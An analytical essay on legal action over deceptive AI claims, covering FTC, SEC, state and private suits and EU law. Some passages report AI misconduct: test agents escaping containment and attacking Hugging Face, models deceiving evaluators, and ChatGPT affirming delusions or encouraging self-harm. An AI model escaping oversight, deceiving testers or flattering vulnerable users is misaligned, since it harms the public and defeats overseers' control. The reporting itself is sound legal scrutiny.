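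The five companies were DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Rytr and FBA Machine, according to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024). The FTC later acted against Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media Group. Half of these ten companies offered customers a way to make money. DoNotPay, Workado and Cox allegedly sold products that did not work as advertised, and only the Evolv case was about physical safety. Rytr's case was different from the others because the FTC objected to the reviews its customers could write, not to anything Rytr had told them.

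### Promises of easy income

Air AI sold business coaching together with software that it called "conversational AI". It claimed the software would replace sales and customer service staff and help customers earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days. A membership cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to resell the software cost up to $100,000. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the company took in roughly $19 million and describes the product as, at best, "glitchy software that does not perform as advertised". Air AI never released Sherlock, an analytics program it had promised. It also promised full refunds to customers who did not make enough money, but allegedly seldom paid them.

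Growth Cave claimed that its AI software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload their advertising material by hand and that Growth Cave cost consumers nearly $50 million. Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024) reports that FBA Machine was one of three companies in the original sweep that promised income. FBA Machine said that AI-powered software would help run its customers' online shops, and the FTC put those customers' losses at more than $15.9 million.

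In these cases, the claims about AI mainly made an old promise sound plausible. Customers trusted the seller's forecast of their income, and they could lose money without leaving a machine unsupervised. The cases are therefore good evidence that companies make false claims about AI, but they provide little evidence about overreliance.

### A robot lawyer and a listening service

DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets 'Fever Pitch' of AI Scams*. The FTC based its case on the allegation that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to tell past subscribers about the settlement, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

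Cox Media Group marketed a service called "Active Listening" to advertisers as AI that could pick up conversations through phones and other smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC objected that the service did not do this, so the businesses that bought it were among the people deceived.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies makes Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Schools account for half of its business, and by the time of the case over 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

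According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items without anyone having to empty their pockets. It also claimed that the scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Evolv credited AI for these advantages and said that Express was not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metallic objects.

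A scanner sensitive enough to catch most knives will also react to many laptops and binders, and the FTC's evidence suggests that AI had not removed this trade-off. In October 2022 a student at a school in New York State got a seven-inch knife past an Express scanner, and the knife was used to stab a student. Gizmodo reported that school officials then made the scanner more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%. If that means that half of the students without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning, which would eliminate much of the promised saving in labour.

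In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to find more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that customers might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that students could send harmless items around the scanner.

*FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* (Keller, 2025) also reports that the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time in a 2021 test at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio. It cites an investigation by the television station NBC 5, which found more than 85,000 false alarms for laptops and five detected knives between August 2023 and April 2024, or about 17,000 laptops for every knife. A guard who sees that many false alarms may well stop looking closely, which would make even a correct alarm less useful.

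The FTC's second charge concerned the evidence Evolv showed to buyers. Evolv had promoted a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Keller reports that Evolv published a 25-page version of a 52-page report. This charge may be the more serious of the two, because a school can't safely test a weapons scanner itself and has to depend on someone else's results.

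Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order is in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a judge signed it on December 5, 2024. It bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, test results or the role of AI without competent and reliable evidence, judged in light of all the relevant research.

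Evolv also had to let schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them, unless they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more, or had added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. Presumably the FTC thought the excluded schools knew what they were buying. This makes sense for schools that had tried the scanners first, but less for a large district that bought 15 at once because of the advertising. Schools that cancelled owed nothing further, but they did not get back what they had already paid.

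A co-founder of Evolv said the company was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of the technology". That is hard to reconcile with the first charge, which Ferguson summarized as saying that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. The company's statement that it admitted no wrongdoing is more defensible, since no court tested the allegations.

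The case also does not prove that Evolv's advertising caused the stabbing. That would require evidence of what the school would have done if Evolv had described the scanners accurately. It might have used metal detectors, which could have caught the knife if run well, or it might have had no screening, which would have missed it. The students had probably never seen Evolv's marketing, so any effect on them would have come through the officials who chose the scanner, much as Tesla's claims could have harmed bystanders through the driver. The school district, in Utica, cancelled its contract after the stabbing, according to NBC Chicago.

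### What the FTC can order

The money that defendants pay in these cases is often a tiny part of the amount in the headline.

| Case | Alleged loss | Judgment | Money paid or due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | About $19 million | $18 million | $50,000 |
| Growth Cave, operations manager | Nearly $50 million for the whole scheme | $48.6 million | $35,000 |
| DoNotPay | No total alleged | None | $193,000 |
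| Evolv | No total alleged | None | None |

The two large judgments are mostly suspended. In Air AI's case, the FTC accepted that the company and its operators could not pay. A suspended judgment normally comes due in full if the defendants have lied about their finances, but it doesn't help customers much. If Air AI's customers shared its $50,000 in proportion to their losses, someone who had lost $100,000 would get about $260. Growth Cave's customers should do better, because its two chief executives must sell assets worth millions of dollars, including a house, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps* (2026).

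The law also limits refunds, even when a company has plenty of money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for "a permanent injunction" against anyone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. For many years the FTC used this power to recover money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not allow this. The justices reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct and that the section's wording does not cover past violations. The decision overturned an order to repay about $1.27 billion.

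The FTC can still recover money under Section 19 of the same Act if it shows that the seller broke a specific FTC rule. It could seek refunds from Air AI, for example, because it sued the company under its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. The process is slower without a rule violation, because the FTC must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can also agree to pay as part of a settlement, as DoNotPay did.

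No FTC rule covers the accuracy of AI products in general, so the agency can get refunds more easily from someone who sells a dubious coaching scheme than from a company whose scanner misses knives. If the aim is to prevent injury, refunds should be easier to get from the scanner company, but Congress, not the FTC, would have to make that change.

The commissioners disagreed about how far this limit went in the Evolv case. Melissa Holyoak voted for the ban on misleading claims but dissented from the schools' right to cancel, because Holyoak considered cancelling a contract a form of redress available only under Section 19. Ferguson thought the order was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but lawful. Ferguson argued that the violation was continuing because Evolv was still enforcing contracts it had won through misleading claims. An order to stop collecting future fees applied only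 to future conduct, whereas undoing the contracts would have meant returning the money already paid. Ferguson's reading seems right, but it also shows that the FTC can do little for a customer who has paid in full.

A first deception usually carries no fine, but a company can be penalized for breaking the resulting order. If the FTC issued the order itself, as it did with DoNotPay and Workado, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, as of 2025. Each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe up to about $1.6 million. Evolv and Air AI are under court orders, and a judge can hold them in contempt if they disobey.

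This arrangement gives companies already under an order a good reason to be careful. It does much less to deter a company that has never been caught, especially one that expects to earn more from a false claim than it would spend on lawyers.

### Rytr and the change of policy

In an executive order, President Trump called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the FTC to review its past orders. According to Inside Privacy, the agency first acted on the plan in December, when it set aside its order against Rytr.

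Rytr sells a writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. It said the tool produced detailed reviews containing facts the user had never mentioned, which would almost certainly be false if the user posted them, and that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The FTC also argued that the review feature was unfair because it was likely to injure consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer such a feature. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented.

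A year later Ferguson was chairman and the majority had changed. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both theories, and Rytr agreed to the change. Under the first theory, a supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint had not adequately alleged any of these. It did not claim that anyone had published a false review, and someone could use the tool honestly, by editing a first draft. The commissioners rejected the unfairness theory for similar reasons, because the FTC had included no evidence of injury in the complaint and had assumed that the benefits were negligible.

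Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. That comparison is weak, because a pencil does not invent details about a product its owner has never used. But the later decision is stronger on the evidence. Thousands of generated reviews look suspicious, but the FTC could have investigated where they went before it banned the feature. A defender of the original order could reply that fake reviews are hard to trace and that waiting for proof leaves shoppers unprotected. This argument fairly supports a rule against fake reviews, which the FTC already had by then, but is less convincing as a reason to ban a tool with some honest uses.

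Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* says the reversal suggests that the agency will want evidence of harm before it calls an AI product unfair. The reversal had much less effect on cases about false claims. Rytr's own customers got the writing tool they had paid for. In the order setting the case aside, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. Its actions have been consistent with that promise. It made the Workado order final and sued Air AI in August 2025, then settled with Growth Cave's remaining defendants in January 2026 and with Air AI in March.

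### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings cases over AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders, but imposed no penalty. The company had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed human help.

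These cases protect people who buy shares or investment advice, but not a restaurant customer who gets the wrong order. The same claim can mislead both investors and users, however. The SEC was investigating Evolv from early 2024, according to StateScoop, and shareholders have sued the company over its statements about how well its scanners work. Investors may find it easier to prove harm than a student at a school with a faulty scanner, because they can count the money they lost.

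### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

Of the ten FTC cases, one concerns bodily injury and none concerns what a leading developer said about its general-purpose model. Most of the cases involved crude claims by small companies. A promise of a million dollars is much easier to disprove than a statement that a chatbot is "helpful" or "safe", and small companies are less able to afford a long court fight. The lack of cases against leading developers is therefore only weak evidence that their claims are accurate.

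On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the others include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation began that summer and became public after a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

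Two weeks later the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). According to an unnamed source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

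On October 26 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), a spokesperson said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

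An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Even a formal complaint means only that the FTC has "reason to believe" there is a violation, and by early December 2026 it does not seem to have filed one against either company. An investigation of OpenAI that it opened in 2023 does not seem to have led to a public complaint.

The request for marketing materials bears most directly on false claims. A laboratory incident, however serious, does not by itself deceive consumers, so the FTC would have to compare a company's internal incident reports with what it told its users. If the company had advertised a safeguard as dependable while its records showed the safeguard failing, the case would be fairly simple. If its public statements were cautious, the FTC would have to argue that the company acted unfairly rather than deceptively, and prove substantial injury, which it had found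 missing from the complaint against Rytr.

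## State and private lawsuits over chatbot safety claims

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Between June and November 2026, eleven of them sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and all accused it of making false claims about safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had warned the company's board in September 2025 that the recent deaths of young users were "unacceptable" (MLex, 2025). As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether any of OpenAI's claims was deceptive.

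### What Florida says OpenAI advertised

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, and named both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Two of the complaint's ten counts, deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, are mainly about what OpenAI told people. The others mostly concern ChatGPT's design, missing warnings and the collection of children's data, and the last is public nuisance. The state claims direct knowledge only of what the defendants said in public. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", based largely on news reports, studies and other people's lawsuits.

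One campaign, "Generations of Farming", shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm by recording harvests, mapping seed plantings and diagnosing crop problems. Another follows a family tamale business, where ChatGPT writes code, works out prices and deals with staffing issues. Other advertisements show it planning recipes, car repairs and self-care, and social media posts encourage people to use it to manage their health. On LinkedIn, OpenAI told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that the advertisements for these everyday uses did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

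Leaving that out is deceptive only if the advertisements imply that ChatGPT is more dependable than it is. Florida offers no evidence that ChatGPT makes mistakes when mapping seeds or pricing tamales. Florida's examples of errors come from news, law, tax and medicine. Lawyers have filed papers citing court cases that ChatGPT invented, for example, and a court fined one of them $10,000. The promotion closest to that legal work is a help page that recommends ChatGPT's "deep research" feature for reports and literature reviews. The claims and the errors match most closely in health, where OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for the same use that Florida says it handles badly.

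Florida has more detailed evidence about safety testing. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI later admitted that GPT-4o's answers had "skewed" towards being "overly supportive but disingenuous". These facts would contradict a promise of thorough testing, but Florida quotes no advertisement that made one. The closest statement it cites is OpenAI's published safety framework, which it says required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems.

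### Checking the error figures

Florida overstates its best-known statistic. It claims that about 45% of questions about world events put to chatbots "produce errors and misrepresent news content". In the 2025 study, which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union, journalists judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT and three other assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but many of those problems were missing or misleading sources, and 20% of the answers had major inaccuracies. Google's Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 36% of ChatGPT's. Florida could have quoted the 36% figure with little harm to its case, because that rate is still bad for a product promoted as reliable.

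The state also misdescribes a medical study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which it cites as showing that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and had some use a chatbot and others use whatever they normally would at home. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases at most, no better than the others. But the AI models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Much of the failure arose because people left out symptoms or did not pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's reply.

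This is better evidence of deception than Florida's version, because it shows how a true and impressive test score could mislead patients about the help they will get. But the models were from 2024, so the result can't show how well people do with models on sale in 2026.

Two other sources need similar care. Florida takes examples of conspiracy theories from a Washington Post review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from links that users chose to share, so they were not a random sample, and the examples do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors. The state also cites an MIT study to show that ChatGPT harms thinking. In that study, 15 of the 18 people who wrote with AI (83%) could not remember a passage they had just written.

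### Did anyone see the claim and act on it?

The table lists the main injuries in Florida's complaint. All the descriptions are allegations.

| Injury | ChatGPT's alleged part | Claim by OpenAI that someone allegedly saw and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for lawyers | Invented court cases | None identified |
| Death of Sam Nelson after taking drugs, 2025 | Advised that a combination was safe | None identified |
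| Suicides of Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, 2025 | Encouraged them or failed to get help | None identified |
| Shooting at Florida State University, 2025 | Answered the gunman's questions beforehand | None identified |
| Killing of two University of South Florida students, 2026 | Gave advice on avoiding detection | None identified |
| Killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, then Soelberg's suicide, 2025 | Confirmed paranoid beliefs | None identified |
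| Allan Brooks's weeks of delusion | Insisted that an imaginary discovery was real | No advertisement, but Brooks believed the chatbot and paid for an upgrade |

Florida does allege reliance in general terms. It claims that OpenAI's promotion led users to believe ChatGPT could diagnose illnesses, and that Florida consumers relied on promises of safety when deciding whether to use it. It presents Nelson's death as a consequence of OpenAI promoting ChatGPT for health uses, but doesn't say Nelson had seen any of that promotion. This omission matters most for the fraudulent misrepresentation count, because Florida's court rules require a plaintiff to describe a fraud in detail.

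Some of the claims also came too late to have influenced the people involved in Adam Raine's death or the Florida State shooting, both in April 2025. Altman's line about "Ph.D. level experts" dates from August 2025, and the farming campaign began in 2026. Earlier promotion could have influenced them, but Florida would need to identify it.

In the cases of planned violence, the relevant claim is that ChatGPT is safe, not that it is accurate. Florida objects that ChatGPT's answers were useful to the Florida State gunman, and a more reliable chatbot could have been more dangerous. The gunman did not need to believe that ChatGPT was safe, and the victims, like the bystanders in the Tesla case, had no chance to rely on that claim. Someone else could have relied on it, such as a parent who let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI had described it as safe. An advertisement could plausibly lead to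 a teenager's injury in this way, but Florida has not yet named such a parent.

The state describes reliance most clearly in Brooks's case. Brooks repeatedly asked whether a supposed mathematical breakthrough was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was not role-playing. It also said that working out the theory further would require the paid version, which Brooks bought immediately. ChatGPT made these reliability claims in conversation, and OpenAI never advertised them. The chat log would show a court what Brooks read and when, but nobody has produced a similar record of which advertisements the other people saw.

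### The states that followed

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially those made to parents. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, and to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI chose for its app. Parents are much more likely to see an age rating than a company blog post. The second main charge is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent.

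Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23, with one count under its deceptive trade practices law and one under a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Texas wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that OpenAI is a leading competitor of Elon Musk, who was funding Attorney General Ken Paxton's Senate campaign. This connection is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the allegations false.

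The number of suits is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it may seem. The eight October suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. Texas's complaint repeats phrases from Florida's, such as the charge that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Eleven attorneys general have decided that the case is worth bringing, but they have not each investigated the facts independently.

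California's suit, filed on November 16, is about a different kind of claim: how safely OpenAI tests its models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and under constant oversight, yet it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. California also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

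A promise about testing can be false, just like a promise about a product. But California attributes the attack to poor containment and a culture that put growth first, not to anyone believing OpenAI's assurances. Admitting that the test environment was weak would not have stopped the agents. It might have brought earlier pressure from customers or regulators, but that effect is less direct than an advertisement's effect on a user.

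OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if other laboratories have the same problem, that does not answer the charge that OpenAI described its own testing inaccurately, though it may be a reason to investigate them too.

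| Suit | Claims about advertising or public statements | Claims about design, testing or children's data | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | ChatGPT is reliable, and safe for teenagers | Defective design, no effective age checks, data from under-13s | Yes |
| Eight states, October 14 | ChatGPT is safe, especially for children, and reliable | Children's data and manipulative design; Iowa adds a count on testing agents | Not one of the two main charges |
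| Texas, October 23 | ChatGPT is safe and reliable | Age checks and children's online safety | No |
| California, November 16 | OpenAI tests its models securely | Unsafe testing | Yes |

Florida and California both use public nuisance law, which was central to the opioid cases. Florida says the nuisance is the harm that ChatGPT itself does to public health, while California says it is the danger that OpenAI's experiments pose to anyone with an internet-connected computer, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

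The main rulings in the Florida case so far have been about which court should hear it. By July the case was in federal court, and the state wanted it moved back to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state court does not seem to have ruled on that request by early December.

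### Private suits

Families and users have also brought many suits. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its partners filed four in San Francisco on October 14 and about a dozen before that. California's courts are handling many of these cases together.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and helped him plan his suicide. Most of their claims concern the product's design and lack of warnings, but they also accuse OpenAI, under California's unfair competition law, of promoting safety features that it knew often failed. However, they say Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so his trust could have grown from months of helpful answers without any advertising.

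Marketing was a larger part of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. The company had promoted its characters as "AIs that feel alive". Garcia also objected to characters that presented themselves as real people or as therapists. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including one under Florida's deceptive practices law. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the slogan or the characters' statements had influenced Setzer.

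Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, under California's law against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, they want to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, whereas such suits usually cite promotional claims. Florida and Texas also quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world".

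In a deception case, such warnings suggest that a company knew about a danger, but they also make it harder to argue that the company hid it. The remark about the end of the world is also weak evidence because a prediction about AI in general is of little use in judging whether ChatGPT is safe for a 15-year-old. The states would do better to compare specific promises to parents with the results of OpenAI's own tests.

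### What a state must prove, and what a family must prove

Florida's test for deception is much like the FTC's, so the state does not have to prove that an advertisement caused a death or other physical harm. It can seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was deceptive.

The law works this way because penalties are meant to punish and deter false claims, whereas damages compensate a particular person for a loss. If the state had to trace an injury to an advertisement before seeking penalties, it could do little about a dangerous claim until someone had been hurt.

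Such penalties can become very large in California. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The state did not have to prove that the marketing had deceived or injured any individual patient.

The size of a penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If a Florida court treated ten false advertisements as ten violations, OpenAI would owe at most $100,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people who saw an advertisement, the maximum would be $10 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose the maximum, but the method of counting could affect the penalty more than any finding about how misleading the advertisements were.

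Florida's deceptive practices law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which helps explain why the state added negligence and product liability counts seeking damages. On those counts, the state must prove that OpenAI's conduct was a cause of the harm, including the deaths. The deaths are useful background to the deception count.

An injured person who sues over a false statement normally has to show that somebody relied on it and that the injury would not have happened otherwise. Proving this can be impossible even when a claim has injured people. Suppose a false safety claim raises the number of injuries among a group of users from 10 to 12. The claim caused two of the injuries, but nobody knows which two. For each of the 12 injured people, the chance that the claim caused the injury is 2 in 12, or about 17%. A civil court generally requires more than 50%. With statistics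 alone, nobody could win unless the claim had more than doubled the number of injuries.

Evidence about the individual can overcome this problem. A chat log might show that a person asked whether a drug was safe, received a wrong answer and acted on it the same evening. Such evidence usually supports a claim about the product's design better than one about its advertising, so families have a good reason to concentrate on design.

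California's unfair competition law sets different standards for the state and for private plaintiffs. The attorney general can sue without having lost anything. Since 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A private plaintiff who alleges deception must also have relied on it. The nonprofits may be able to show a loss, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a threat to its mission. But it would be hard for them to show that they relied on the companies' claims, because they quote the companies' own warnings.

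### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI can fairly argue that "safety is core to our mission" is puffery, a statement of values that no test could disprove. It can also point to the word "helps" in "helps keep teens safe by default", though a parent would still infer that the default settings usually work. The company's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks is not puffery, but Florida quotes it without offering evidence that it is false.

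**Visible warnings.** ChatGPT's chat window carries a notice that it can make mistakes, which Florida does not mention. The notice helps OpenAI against the charge that it concealed errors, though users see it only after the advertisement has already influenced them, and experiments have found that such notices have weak effects. It helps much less against the charge that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers, because someone who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes would not expect it to encourage self-harm.

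In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. The first point matters more because Adam certainly saw the chatbot's messages. But a warning loses much of its value if the chatbot then continues the conversation. Florida cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief caution before providing detailed, dangerous advice.

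OpenAI also told the court that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and it blamed his death on misuse of the product. An existing illness makes causation harder to prove, but an injury can have more than one legal cause. The illness may also make a safety promise more important, since a false promise can do the most harm to vulnerable people.

The argument is stronger when someone else commits a crime. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If ChatGPT gave the gunman only facts that were easy to find elsewhere, the victims' families will struggle to show that the chatbot made a difference. They can reply that the danger was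 foreseeable and point to a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its model might give "advice on committing crimes".

Whether ChatGPT is a product affects liability for defective design, but a deception claim can also concern a service. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

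**Section 230** of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why a person defamed in a social media post usually can't sue the site. OpenAI invoked it against the Raines. The argument for applying it to chatbots is that their answers recombine what other people have written and respond to the user's own words. But the law doesn't protect a company from liability for information that it helped to create, even "in part", and ChatGPT composes its replies. Section 230 may cover a passage that ChatGPT copies from a website, but it seems a poor fit for months of personal conversation. It can't protect the advertisements, because OpenAI wrote them.

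**Free speech.** The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so this defence mainly concerns the chatbot's answers. In *Garcia*, Conway was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the characters' output was speech. The widow of a man killed at Florida State has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Users also have an interest in receiving information, including about guns, drugs and suicide. A company that feared liability for every answer on these subjects might refuse to discuss them, even with people seeking help.

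The defence should therefore be stronger against some remedies than others. An order that OpenAI stop telling parents ChatGPT is safe unless it has evidence would restrict only advertising. Florida's request to halt the building of new models goes much further, and a false advertisement alone could hardly justify it. The state would have to show that the models themselves are dangerous, which it could try to do under its negligence, product liability or nuisance counts.

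## Rules and cases outside the United States

The European Union bans misleading marketing to consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Member countries must write the directive's goals into their own laws, so each country enforces them through its own regulators or courts. The directive, available on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, covers much of the same conduct as the FTC's test for deception.

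### Misleading acts and omissions in the EU

Under Article 6, marketing is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The deception must concern a subject the article lists, such as a product's risks, its fitness for purpose, the results to expect from using it, or the "results and material features" of tests on it. Workado's 98.3% figure, a real result from a test on academic text, would fit the category of test results well.

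A trader breaches Article 7 by omitting information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or by hiding it, stating it unclearly or giving it too late. Authorities must take account of the space and time available, so a missing caveat is easier to excuse in a ten-second advertisement than on a company's website. The directive allows ordinary puffery. But if a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of people vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity, authorities judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group.

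The directive protects only consumers, so a hospital that buys software to summarise patients' records has to rely on other laws. In the United States, the FTC has also acted for business customers. The directive's term "transactional decision" is also narrower than the American idea of materiality. It means a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or using a contractual right. If a claim persuades an owner to stop checking a machine they would have bought and kept anyway, it doesn't obviously affect any of these decisions.

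### Italy's cases on hallucination warnings

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, applied this definition to overreliance. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for telling users too little about hallucinations. In its opening notice, AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek's chatbot over a rival's is a transactional decision, even though the chatbot is free. It said that without a proper warning, people would make that choice mistakenly believing they could fully rely on the answers. AGCM added that the same belief could affect their later decisions about health, money or legal problems.

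DeepSeek already displayed the words "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM considered them too vague, and they appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. To find anything more, users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and open the terms of use, which were also only in English.

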